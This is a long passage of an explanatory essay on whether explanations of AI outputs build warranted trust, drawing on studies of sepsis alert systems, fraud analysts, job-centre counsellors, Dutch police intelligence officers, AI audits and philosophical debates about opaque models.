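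The team also discussed turning Sepsis Watch off if it did not improve care. They registered a clinical trial with targets set in advance, and an outside board monitored safety. These arrangements could help the doctors' trust pass Jacovi and colleagues' causal test. If the system got worse and the hospital turned it off, the calls would stop, so a doctor who knew only that the calls kept coming would have some evidence that the system still worked. The strength of that evidence would depend on how quickly the hospital noticed a decline and whether it was willing to give up a system it had worked on for years.

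The doctors' trust also changed with experience. Sendak and colleagues think staff may have given the model too much weight early in the pilot and then adjusted. Over time, the nurses learned to put a patient's score in context before calling.

### What the calls cost the nurses

Without an explanation, the nurses had to persuade doctors in other ways. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, said doctors sometimes asked why the AI had flagged a patient as needing attention. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," she said in a story that Machine Learning Times republished. Some doctors were indifferent to the warnings or suspicious of them.

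Elish, an anthropologist who took part in Sendak and colleagues' study, also wrote *Repairing Innovation* with Watkins. They call the nurses' response "repair work". The new system had disturbed the usual relations between nurses and doctors, and the nurses had to restore them while still getting their message across. The nurses worked out how to present a risk score to each doctor, and handled the tension when a doctor did not welcome the call. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that the nurses drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue such work, even though systems like Sepsis Watch depend on it.

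A written explanation might have made these calls easier, but it could also have made them too persuasive. A nurse who could say that the model had flagged a patient's heart rate and white cell count would sound more convincing whether or not the warning was right. The doctor would benefit only if the reasons helped her tell a real case from a false alarm.

The nurses could pass on a warning and add what they knew about the patient, but they couldn't examine the model's reasoning for the doctor, which shows a limit of delegated examination. A doctor who trusted a nurse's judgement had good reason to take the call seriously. That trust gave the doctor a reason to trust the model only if the nurses had seen enough of its results to know how often it was right, and would have told the doctors when it was wrong.

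### TREWS: trust from experience and colleagues

A sepsis system that did provide explanations produced similar evidence. In *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, Smith says that Johns Hopkins University and the company Bayesian Health developed this system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). TREWS displays its alerts in the patient's electronic record, and clinicians then confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert or put it on hold.

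The alert page listed the measurements that the model used and put a star next to the most important ones. The developers calculated importance by replacing one value at a time with the average for all patients:

importance of a measurement = size of change in predicted risk when the average replaces the patient's value

The stars showed which values had moved the prediction most, but not by how much. This method can also understate the influence of two measurements that carry much the same information. If the developers replaced one of them with the average, the model could still use the other, so the predicted risk might hardly change.

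*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 doctors and seven nurses at a 285-bed hospital that used TREWS. None of them fully understood the model. Some thought it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous system had, but it actually used complex patterns learned from past records. Lack of time also limited how much the clinicians explored features such as the stars. But they did not think understanding the logic behind an alert would change their decisions.

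They gave other reasons for trusting the system. They had seen how it behaved with different patients, colleagues or department heads had recommended it, and they had heard how the developers tested it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled his or her own. The clinicians' trust was extrinsic in Jacovi and colleagues' terms, like that of Ferrario and Loi's experienced physician.

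TREWS alerts were also easy to check without an explanation. At the clinicians' request, the developers had designed the system to alert only after signs of organ dysfunction appeared, so doctors could examine the patient and judge for themselves whether sepsis was likely. On Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit account, this made checking the conclusion so easy that checking the reasons was hardly worthwhile. Waiting for these signs also made the warnings later than they could have been. Some of Henry and colleagues' participants, considering alerts that came before any visible symptoms, wanted evidence from clinical trials or said they would first need to see the system prove right about patients they had dismissed.

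According to records from five hospitals, the system raised 31,591 alerts over two years, and clinicians entered an assessment for 89% of them, about three-quarters within about three hours. Henry and colleagues report that staff using most other systems respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts. But the records do not show how many clinicians read the stars. Page-view counts would not show this either, because the stars were on the same page as the assessment form. Researchers would need eye-tracking, or a version of the page on which users had to click to see the stars.

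Clinicians' experience with alerts may also reveal some faults more readily than others. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed, so they would probably notice if that share dropped sharply. They would find it harder to notice patients the system had missed. TREWS detected 82% of sepsis cases. If a change in the hospital's record-keeping reduced this to 60%, and false alarms fell in proportion, clinicians would still confirm 38% of the alerts they assessed, and the system would seem as reliable as before.

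The interviews took place at one hospital in 2018 and 2019, with people who had used the system for at least six months. Clinicians who disliked it may have been less willing to take part. More recent work suggests that explanations matter more to some clinicians. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes interviews by Hassan and colleagues in which clinicians called explanations essential to trust, especially when they disagreed with the AI. The review *Artificial intelligence in primary care* describes trust as "fundamentally relational" but also reports that clinicians want transparency and worry about having to justify an AI's recommendations to patients. Intensive-care staff in *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* wanted transparency, consistent accuracy and a role in the design.

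These findings conflict with the TREWS interviews less than they seem to. Clinicians can want an explanation to be available and still seldom use it, particularly if they can examine the patient instead. A family doctor who has to tell a patient why a computer recommends a drug needs an explanation, whereas a hospital doctor responding to a sepsis alert mainly needs to know whether the patient is ill.

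Patients seem to have done better when clinicians responded to TREWS quickly. Roy Adams and colleagues studied patients with sepsis who had an alert before they received antibiotics. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rate of death in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Among patients whom the system also flagged as high risk, it was 4.5 points lower, Medical Xpress (2022) reported.

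This was not a randomised trial, however. Clinicians may have responded fastest on well-staffed wards, or to patients whose sepsis was easiest to recognise and treat, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for such differences. Several of the researchers also had financial ties to Bayesian Health. Even if faster responses caused the whole reduction, that would be evidence only for the alerts, because the study did not compare alerts with and without the stars.

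### Tested performance instead of explanation

If clinicians can use a system well without understanding it, hospitals may do better to focus on testing it. The philosopher Alex John London made an influential argument for this view in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still know little about the causes of many illnesses. London argued that when medical knowledge is this limited, careful tests of an AI system's accuracy matter more than an explanation of its reasoning.

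Sendak and colleagues make a similar argument with laboratory tests. A doctor who orders a blood test usually knows how often it misses a disease or gives a false alarm, but not exactly how the laboratory produces the result. She relies on specialists and regulators to make sure the test is accurate. On this view, it would be inconsistent to demand an explanation for an AI system's output when nobody demands one for a blood test result.

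The comparison with a blood test is imperfect because a laboratory can calibrate the test against a known standard, while a prediction model's accuracy depends on how each hospital records its data, which patients it treats and when its staff order tests. A model can therefore work well in one hospital and badly in another. Doctors who rely on evaluations from other hospitals may not notice that the model works badly in their own.

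Epic, which sells electronic record systems, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with its own sepsis model. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It scored 0.63 at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, where guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

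This case is strong evidence against relying on a developer's figures, but it isn't clear that explanations would have exposed the problem. The researchers found it by comparing the model's scores with what happened to patients. The model raised no alert for two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, so explanations attached to alerts couldn't have helped them. London's argument still holds if "tested" means tested on the hospital's own patients and again when conditions change. The Sepsis Watch information sheet included instructions for other hospitals to try the model on their own data first. Researchers later tried it on records of about 205,000 visits to four emergency departments run by Summa Health, a community health system.

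A model with good overall accuracy can still fail often in a small group of patients. If a model is right for 93% of patients under 80 and 63% of those 80 or over, and one patient in ten is in the older group, its overall accuracy is 90%. Jabbour and colleagues' biased models had faults of this kind, and clinicians had a chance to notice them in the heat maps. Most of the harm remained, though, so explanations shown to clinicians are a weak substitute for testing the model separately on older patients.

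Such tests need a lot of data. A hospital needs records of about 250 patients with sepsis to estimate a detection rate of about 80% to within five percentage points. A small hospital that treats ten such patients a month would need about two years to collect them. It would need about 20 years to get the same precision for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, and its equipment, staff and patients would all have changed by then. Small hospitals therefore have to pool data with others or accept that they know little about how a model performs for some of their patients.

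Explanations may be more useful to the people who run these tests than to a clinician treating one patient. Someone who looked through several hundred of a model's heat maps would have a fair chance of noticing that they often highlighted bone in older patients, and could then check the model's accuracy for that group. A clinician who saw only one of those maps could easily dismiss the highlighted bone as an oddity.

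## Explanations in offices: fraud review, job centres and police intelligence

People who use AI systems in offices often can't check the output as directly as a doctor who receives a sepsis alert and can examine the patient. A fraud analyst who blocks a payment may never find out whether the customer was honest, and a job-centre counsellor who predicts that someone will be out of work for a year has to wait a year to find out whether the prediction was right. Explanations could therefore be more useful in offices than in hospitals, if they reach the people who make the decisions.

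### Explanations that stay with the engineers

Explanations often don't reach office staff. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and the others described how such tools worked in practice. The most common readers of explanations were the engineers who built the models. They used the explanations to check whether the factors that counted most made sense and to find the causes of bad predictions.

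Of the eight examples that Bhatt and colleagues list, five involved engineers and three involved experts in the subject (loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators). None of the explanations went to the borrower, the policyholder or the person whose post was removed.

Organisations kept explanations internal for several reasons. Some kinds took too long to calculate while a customer waited, and others could reveal private data. Explanations also often contradicted experts' beliefs, partly because the models had learned correlations that were not causal. Engineers can use these contradictions to find faults, but companies have little wish to show them to customers. Some organisations had experts judge the explanations before users saw them.

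That precaution could make explanations less informative. Suppose a loan model relies on a meaningless quirk in the data. One explanation tool reveals this, while another lists income and debt. If the company chooses the tool whose output looks more sensible to its loan officers, it will choose the one that hides the fault. Bhatt and colleagues report that many organisations thought explanations had to match experts' intuition closely to be used successfully.

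Engineers may have dominated less than the interviews suggest. About half of the interviewees who described explanation tools in use were engineers or research scientists, and most of their organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that studies good practice in AI. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), which came out of a later workshop with the same group, also concludes that explanations were not reaching outsiders, but it cites these interviews as evidence. Today's chatbots show reasons and sources directly to the public, so the finding now applies better to models that score loans or insurance claims than to AI in general.

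Users can benefit from explanations that only engineers read, if the engineers fix the problems they find. But as Ferrario and Loi argued about medical AI, the user's reason for trust would then be the improved model's record. Explanations play a more direct role when a professional reads them before deciding someone else's case.

### Fraud analysts and real transactions

Online retailers use models to score the fraud risk of card payments. One large retailer's model gave scores from 0 to 1,000. The retailer generally accepted payments that scored below 500, rejected those above 617 and sent the uncertain ones in between to human analysts. A customer whose payment falls in that range depends on an analyst who can see the model's score and perhaps an explanation of it.

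*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), a study mostly by employees of the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested whether explanations help with this job. Three professional analysts reviewed real past payments from the uncertain range. They judged 200 with only the payment details, then 200 with the model's score as well, and then 900 with the score and an explanation. The explanations came from three widely used tools (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter), and each listed the six factors that had moved the score most, with those that raised the risk in red and those that lowered it in green.

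Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts under conditions closer to their ordinary work. They reduced the share of fraudulent payments from half to 15%, which was the real rate. The analysts could pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they could at work, and they judged 500 payments under each condition. Two new conditions showed random factors or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address.

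| What analysts saw | Accuracy (50% fraud) | Seconds per payment (50% fraud) | Accuracy (15% fraud) | Seconds per payment (15% fraud) | Revenue lost (15% fraud) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
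| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With random factors | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant factors | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the first experiment, the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe that recovery as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. The analysts also worked through the conditions in order, so they had already practised on 400 other payments before they saw explanations.

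In the second experiment, by contrast, the score made analysts both faster and more accurate, so there was no lost accuracy for explanations to recover. Adding a real explanation did not significantly change accuracy or lost revenue, and analysts took significantly longer with SHAP and TreeInterpreter.

Accuracy is a poor measure of this work when fraud is rare. An analyst who approved every payment in the second experiment would have been right about 85% of the time, which beats every row in the table, while stopping no fraud at all. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured the money at stake:

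revenue lost = losses from wrong decisions / revenue if every decision were right

They estimated that approving a fraudulent payment of $100 costs the retailer $300, including penalties and the further fraud it encourages. They put the cost of blocking an honest payment of $100 lower, at $80, because some customers pay another way and most come back. If fraudulent and honest payments were equally large on average, approving everything would lose about 13% of the possible revenue. The analysts lost 8.9% with the score alone, so by this measure they did better than approving everything.

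The times appear to include ten minutes for each payment that an analyst passed to a senior colleague. If so, about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved came from fewer referrals (2.2% of payments instead of 5.9%), and the analysts' own decisions became only slightly quicker. Referrals would also account for about six of the 16 seconds that SHAP added.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic amount of fraud distorted the first experiment. The analysts did behave as if fraud were rare, rejecting at most about a quarter of the payments although half were fraudulent. But the mix of payments cannot be the whole explanation. If half of the payments in the second experiment had been fraudulent, and the analysts had caught the same share of frauds and blocked the same share of honest payments, the score would still have raised their accuracy from about 65% with the details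 alone to about 69%. With real explanations, their accuracy would have been about 64% to 65%. Chance may have played a large part in the first result, which depended on only 200 payments without the score and 200 with it.

Explanations may have made analysts worse at catching fraud. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with a real explanation. The drop could be due to chance, since 500 payments included only about 75 frauds, but there is no sign in these figures that explanations helped analysts catch more.

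Real explanations made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of their decision for 24% of payments when they saw only the score, and for 27% to 36% when they also saw a real explanation. Explanations made of random or irrelevant factors did not raise their confidence, and the analysts rated the quality of that information much lower. Unlike many people in the experiments with empty explanations, these professionals could tell when an explanation was worthless. But they lost about as much revenue with real explanations as with worthless ones, so the real ones did little more than raise confidence.

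The analysts may also have learned to skip the explanations. They saw SHAP's first and the random and irrelevant ones last, and they worked faster with the random ones than with SHAP's. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had become better at ignoring unhelpful explanations. That would be sensible for someone who reviews payments all day, but it would also mean that a retailer couldn't assume its analysts were checking the model's reasons.

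In interviews afterwards, the analysts said the explanations had pointed them to parts of the payment record. They wanted more context, such as how the highlighted factors compared with the company's past decisions, and a screen that gathered the relevant details so they didn't have to search for them. These requests fit Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of explanations as a way to save effort, since a list of six factors saves little work if the analyst still has to look each one up.

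Both experiments used the same three people, so they can't show how analysts in general respond. Even so, these results give an honest customer no reason to expect fairer treatment from an analyst who has seen an explanation.

### Job-centre counsellors who disagreed with the model

The fraud experiments used past payments. Counsellors at six job centres in a European country, apparently Portugal, used a model's predictions about people who had just lost their jobs. *Predicting, explaining, and understanding risk of long-term unemployment*, from an earlier project in Portugal, found that case workers might not understand even simple statistical models, and proposed using a more accurate but more complicated model with SHAP explanations.

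*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which ran from October 2019 to June 2020. Counsellors had to rate each registered person's risk of being out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. The model gave its own assessment, which the counsellor could keep or change. At three centres, 79 counsellors also saw the six factors that SHAP ranked highest, while 77 counsellors at the other three saw none. The researchers later checked who had stayed unemployed.

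SHAP divides a prediction among the factors behind it. Suppose a model estimates the average person's risk at 20%. Adding someone's age alone would raise the estimate to 40%, adding only the fact that they receive a certain benefit would raise it to 30%, and adding both would raise it to 60%. Age contributes 20 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so SHAP assigns age the average, 25 points. The benefit gets 15 by the same method, and together they account for the whole rise of 40 points. With more factors, SHAP averages over every order in which they could be added.

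The list of factors describes the model, but a counsellor can easily take it as a fact about the world. If "over 56" is at the top, age raised the model's estimate of risk, but this doesn't prove that age keeps this person out of work. The list was also one-sided for both high-risk and low-risk assessments. For a high-risk assessment, the counsellor saw six factors that had raised the estimate and none that had lowered it.

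*Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021) reports that explanations slightly raised counsellors' confidence but had a negligible effect on the quality of their decisions.

Wan and colleagues found a larger effect when college education was among the listed factors. The model tended to treat a degree as a sign of higher risk. The counsellors seem to have believed the opposite, since at the centres without explanations they often lowered the model's risk assessment for graduates. When assessing 5,728 people whom the model had rated high risk, counsellors who saw explanations were right less often than those who didn't, by about 14 percentage points when college education was one of the top six factors and by 3.5 points when it wasn't.

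Most of the additional damage came when counsellors changed the assessment. Changing a high-risk rating was usually a mistake even without explanations. Among graduates for whom education was a top factor, ratings that counsellors changed were right less often than ratings they kept, by about 16 points without explanations and about 28 points with them. Wan and colleagues think a factor that looked wrong drew counsellors' attention away from the rest of the person's record. A counsellor who might otherwise have weighed a graduate's age and work history could have seen "college education" listed as a risk, decided that the model was wrong and lowered the rating.

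This result is unusual evidence that professionals read explanations during real work. The list always looked much the same, so if its effect depended on whether it mentioned college, counsellors must have read at least some of it. The result also shows how an explanation can expose a disagreement without helping to settle it. A counsellor could see from the list that the model counted a degree as a risk, but not why it did so or whether this had proved right in the past.

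The figures are less certain than they look. The researchers assigned whole job centres to the two groups, three to each, but appear to have calculated the margins of error as if every decision were independent. If graduates near one of the centres had unusual difficulty finding work, that could explain part of the result. The pandemic also began halfway through the trial and changed the job market that the model and the counsellors were predicting. In a normal year, the counsellors' faith in a degree might have led to more accurate predictions.

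Explanations that agreed with counsellors' beliefs had a different effect. In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) used the same trial to study counsellors' confidence, which they rated from 1 to 5. The researchers identified the seven factors that best predicted counsellors' final assessments, such as age and receiving a social integration subsidy. They then compared cases in which at least four of these factors were among SHAP's top six with cases in which none were. Confidence in the first group, relative to the second, was 0.28 points higher at centres with explanations than at centres without. When the first group was instead compared with cases that had two or fewer of these factors in the top six, the effect shrank to 0.03 points, too small to matter much in practice.

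The method may also fail to separate counsellors' own beliefs from the model's influence. The researchers inferred those beliefs from assessments that counsellors made after seeing the model's rating, so counsellors who often kept that rating would appear to hold beliefs that matched the model. Still, the finding suggests how confidence could grow without good reason. A familiar list reassures a counsellor because it matches what she already thinks, and it would match just as well if she and the model made the same mistake.

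The counsellors could not discover such mistakes because nobody told them how their assessments turned out. Clinicians who used TREWS could learn from experience when its alerts were reliable, but a counsellor could use the job-centre model for months and gain little evidence about its accuracy. Wan and colleagues recommend telling counsellors how their assessments turned out and why the model had come to link a degree with higher risk. Feedback on outcomes would be useful even to counsellors who never read an explanation, since they could learn how often to trust the rating. It would also help the people they advise, who had to rely on both the counsellor and the model.

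### Police officers who replaced the predictions

The counsellors could at least see a list of factors and dispute it. In the Dutch police, a group of intelligence officers had to interpret crime predictions for others without being able to see how the model had arrived at them. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) is an ethnography that followed the introduction of this system for 31 months, observing the work as it happened rather than setting up an experiment.

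The model predicted where and when crimes would occur. The intelligence officers' job was to translate the machine learning specialists' results for the police managers who were supposed to use them.

The officers' role grew in three stages. At first they were messengers who passed the predictions on. Then they became interpreters, who explained to managers what a prediction meant. Finally they became curators, who decided what was worth presenting. Because they could not find out how the model reached its predictions, they came to replace those predictions with their own judgement. As in the proverb in the study's title, they knew little about the model but the managers knew less, and this gave the officers a good deal of influence.

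An officer's interpretation can be a sensible account of local crime without explaining why the model made its prediction. Suppose the model gives a street a high risk of burglary on Thursday evening, and the officer knows that a prolific burglar has just left prison and lives nearby. That may be an excellent reason to send a patrol, but the model may have had no information about the burglar and flagged the street for another reason. A manager who hears the prediction and the officer's interpretation together could easily believe that he has learned how the model works.

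The officers' choices could improve the advice or leave it unchanged. Suppose 30% of a model's warnings are right, and an officer passes on about half of them. If her choice is unrelated to which ones are right, 30% of those she passes on will be right too, although each now comes with a convincing reason. If her local knowledge lets her pass on 60% of the right warnings and only 40% of the wrong ones, the share that are right rises to about 39%.

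A manager who saw only the selected warnings could not tell these situations apart. The police could find out by recording the warnings that officers dropped and later comparing them with the ones they passed on. This would be harder than checking a sepsis alert, because an evening without a burglary might mean that the prediction was wrong or that the patrol scared the burglar away.

Selecting predictions by plausibility would also remove some of the model's most useful warnings. An officer who passes on only the predictions that make sense to her mostly tells managers what an experienced officer would have told them anyway. A model might add a correct warning about an unlikely street, but that is the warning she has the least reason to pass on.

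Managers can easily trust the wrong part of such a system. If officers were already substituting their own judgement for the model's, the model could get worse while the advice managers received, and their confidence in it, hardly changed. By Jacovi and colleagues' causal test, that confidence would not be warranted trust in the model. It could be warranted trust in the officers, provided they were good at their jobs and managers would notice if their work got worse. But managers who thought the advice came from the model might buy more such models, or replace the officers whose knowledge the advice depended on.

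Nurses who relay sepsis alerts cannot look inside their model either, but they pass the warning to a doctor who can examine the patient and find out whether it was right. The Dutch officers had fewer such checks on their interpretations and more freedom to change the message. Intermediaries who know the subject well may still protect people from a system they cannot examine, but only a record of results can show whether they do.

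### Making an AI decision acceptable

Mayer, van den Broek and Karacic (2025), in *Let me explain*, compared how experts who could no longer overrule an AI system presented its decisions to clients. The experts still had to explain these decisions, and their own authority depended on whether clients accepted them.

The experts' success depended partly on whether clients thought they knew something that others did not, and on whether the two sides had enough contact for the experts to keep up with clients' changing needs. Experts who could keep up adapted their explanations to those needs. Their clients understood the decisions better and were more willing to accept them, which strengthened the experts' authority. Where experts failed to adapt, clients could neither understand nor endorse the decisions, and the experts lost authority.

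These findings help explain why the standard lists of factors achieved so little in the fraud and job-centre experiments. A SHAP list has the same form for every reader, whereas a person can ask what the listener is worried about and leave out what doesn't matter to her. Users who would never open a panel of factors may well listen to a short explanation from an adviser.

However, a client's acceptance is not evidence that the decision was right. An expert who can find the reasons that matter to a client can probably find them for a wrong decision as well as for a right one. Suppose 80% of a system's decisions are right, and clients accept 60% of all decisions without a tailored explanation and 90% with one. If the explanations are equally persuasive for right and wrong decisions, they make clients more satisfied but also raise the number of wrong decisions clients accept from 12 to 18 in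 every 100 decisions.

The experts' position adds to this risk. An expert who loses standing whenever a client rejects a decision has a reason to defend decisions she privately doubts, and less reason to look for faults she can do nothing about. The Dutch intelligence officers, by contrast, could drop predictions they thought were wrong, although nobody could be sure they were dropping the right ones.

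Researchers could separate acceptance from warranted trust by recording how often clients accept decisions that later prove wrong. If tailored explanations led clients to accept more right decisions and fewer wrong ones, clients would be using the explanations to judge the decisions. An equal rise in acceptance of both would mean that the explanations were only making clients more compliant.

A good conversation could produce the better result when the client has information that the system lacks. For example, an adviser might tell a loan applicant that the system turned her down mainly because of an unpaid debt, and she might reply that she paid it off in March. A patient adviser who knows her circumstances is more likely than a printed list to bring out this fact. But if he can't overrule the system, the correction helps her only if he passes it to someone who can.

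## Whether experts and certificates can stand in for the user's own check

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never seen the evidence. They believe it because doctors and scientists told them, and the scientists took some of the evidence on trust from each other. The philosopher John Hardwig drew attention to this kind of dependence in 1985, as Koskinen (2023) recounts in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*. He argued that when researchers divide up the work, none of them has the full justification for the result, so either only the group knows the result or each member knows it partly by trusting the others.

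If scientists can know things in this way, a person who never reads an AI system's explanation might have good reason to trust the system because someone else has examined it. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* suggests having different people question a system and trust it, since one person can't easily do both at the same time. The user then has to decide which examiner to trust.

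### Choosing an expert without being one

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when experts disagree: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, how qualified judges rate them (for example, through degrees and licences), their interests and biases, and how often they have been right before. People deciding whether to trust an AI audit can usually get very little of this evidence.

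A layperson can sometimes follow a public debate and notice that one expert can't answer the other's objections, but audits seldom give her that chance. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) cites work showing that companies usually keep the results of internal audits to themselves, and that outsiders often can't tell whether a company acted on them. Trade secrets can also keep outside auditors from seeing how the company works.

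Agreement between auditors is useful only if they worked independently. Suppose half of all systems are reliable, and an auditor approves 90% of the reliable ones and 30% of the others. One approval raises the chance that a system is reliable to 75%, and a second, independent approval raises it to 90%. If the second auditor only repeated the first one's checks on the same documents, the chance stays at 75%. A user who sees two auditors' logos on a website can't tell whether the chance is 75% or 90%.

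Qualifications are also hard to judge. A patient can look up a doctor's licence, but common standards for AI audits were still in development when Scharowski and colleagues wrote. Users may be able to find out who paid the auditor, but that only gives them a reason to be careful.

An expert's past record can be excellent evidence, because laypeople can often check a prediction that they couldn't have made. Someone who knows no astronomy can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer said it would. The equivalent for an auditor would be a public count of approved systems that later turned out to have serious faults. But many faults in AI systems are never discovered, so an auditor with a clean record may have done careful work or approved systems whose faults nobody noticed.

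### Trusting the rules instead of the system

People often don't know that an AI system played a part in a decision about them, let alone who audited it. Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that the usual models of trust therefore don't fit the public. Those models describe someone who assesses a particular system, decides whether to accept the risk and then acts. Most people lack the expertise to assess the system, may not understand the risk and often have no choice about using it. Even an expert couldn't assess every system she came across.

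Knowles and Richards argue that people can trust AI as an institution, meaning the rules for AI and the means of enforcing them, rather than the companies that make it. A hospital patient seldom investigates her doctor's training, because she assumes that someone else has checked it and can punish a doctor who breaks the rules. Knowles and Richards think the public distrusts AI mainly because it lacks comparable safeguards, rather than because people can't understand how models work. In Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, Knowles says of the public, "It's not their responsibility to keep AI honest." She and Richards want developers to write documentation that external auditors can use, without expecting the public to read it.

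Knowles and Richards, drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, say that people look for an institution to have symbols with an agreed meaning (such as a doctor's white coat), rules that it visibly enforces, and officials who have enough power to act but answer to others for how they use it. People come to trust the institution by seeing its representatives follow and enforce its rules. Knowles and Richards (2024), in *ACM Techbrief*, add that people trust trustworthy AI only if they perceive it as trustworthy.

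But people can see all these signs in an institution that doesn't work. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualifications. Her patients relied on a system of medical credentials that mostly deserves their trust, but it had failed in her case and they had no way of knowing. Durán and Pozzi point out that knowing would have changed the patients' attitude.

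Knowles and Richards say the public has good reason to distrust AI until regulators can hold companies to account. But their theory explains how people come to trust an institution better than how they could tell whether it deserves their trust. Suppose a regulator fines 10 companies in a year for using discriminatory software. It may have caught 10 of 12 offenders or 10 of 200, and the news reports would look much the same. The regulator could show which by inspecting a random sample of systems that nobody had complained about and publishing how many were faulty, a figure the public could understand without knowing how the software works.

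### Can anyone answer for an opaque model?

Auditors and regulators can vouch for an AI system only if they, or someone they rely on, know enough about it. Koskinen argues that nobody knows enough about many of the AI models scientists use.

Her argument begins with trust between scientists. A member of a research team often lacks the expertise to check a colleague's work, so she has to trust him not to be careless or dishonest. Peer review and good records reduce the risk, but they too depend on honest people. Similarly, a biologist can rely on a microscope she doesn't understand because its designers understand it and can take responsibility for it, much as someone crossing a bridge trusts the engineers.

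Koskinen argues that with many AI models, nobody at the end of this chain of trust fully understands the model, because the computation is too fast and complex for any person to follow, including the developers. A biologist could learn how her microscope works, but no amount of study would let her follow everything that matters in a large neural network. The model's classifications may also involve value judgements, such as which kind of mistake is worth risking, and nobody can take full and informed responsibility for those judgements.

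Koskinen illustrates unexpected faults with a small, brightly coloured patch that researchers designed to fool image classifiers. When they put the printed patch in a picture, the classifier identified the scene as a toaster whatever else was there, and it was not entirely clear why. A scientist would notice if a model called a seagull a toaster, but might well miss a subtler mistake. Koskinen accepts that tests can show how reliable a model is, but objects that they don't provide a person who can answer for how it works, which she thinks science needs. She makes an exception for AI that only suggests hypotheses, which scientists then test by other means.

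Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that this standard would rule out human scientists too. Suppose a radiologist diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to plaques in a particular region, describe her training and cite her accuracy on past scans. She can't be certain that the plaques led her to the diagnosis, because people have limited insight into their own thinking. If her colleagues can still trust her, Peters argues, they can also trust a developer who gives similar reasons for a model's output, including the features that influenced it most.

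Developers can also test the explanation by hiding the highlighted features to see whether the model performs worse, changing one feature at a time, or checking whether several explanation tools agree. Peters doesn't claim that current methods are good enough. He would also require developers to work with scientists on the design and to monitor the model in use, and he thinks trust should vary with how much uncertainty remains.

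The radiologist is easier to vouch for than the model, though Peters seems right that science can't require a complete account of how someone reached a conclusion. She can answer questions about a strange case. Her colleagues also know from long experience what sort of mistakes radiologists make, whereas nobody had that kind of experience with the toaster patch until someone designed one.

The tests Peters describes also differ in how much they can establish. Two explanation tools that agree may share the same fault. Durán and Pozzi describe a regress in which a developer uses one tool to explain the model, then needs another to show that the first is sound, and so on. Hiding part of an image avoids the regress because it tests the model directly, but then the evidence comes from that experiment, and the explanation serves mainly to identify what to test. This supports a modest role for explanations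 in an audit, one that doesn't require the user to read them.

Koskinen and Peters also disagree about responsibility. In a later reply that Peters quotes, Koskinen says developers can be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for a tool even if they can't take informed responsibility for its results. Peters objects that this is too lenient, since developers choose the training data, run the tests and decide when to release the model. For users, legal responsibility may be the more useful kind. A developer that has to pay for the harm its model causes has a strong reason to test the model, whether or not anyone can follow its computations. That gives users some reason to trust the model, provided that people it harms can prove it and the developer can't easily avoid paying.

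### When good results are not enough

Durán and Pozzi examine computational reliabilism, the view that people can justifiably rely on a model if there is good evidence that it usually gives sound results, even if no one understands its inner workings. The evidence includes the model's technical performance, the science that went into it and other researchers' scrutiny of its results.

They give the example of BenevolentAI, whose system identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team that had used the system then advised caution with those patients. Scientists corrected the advice without needing to know how the model had identified the drug.

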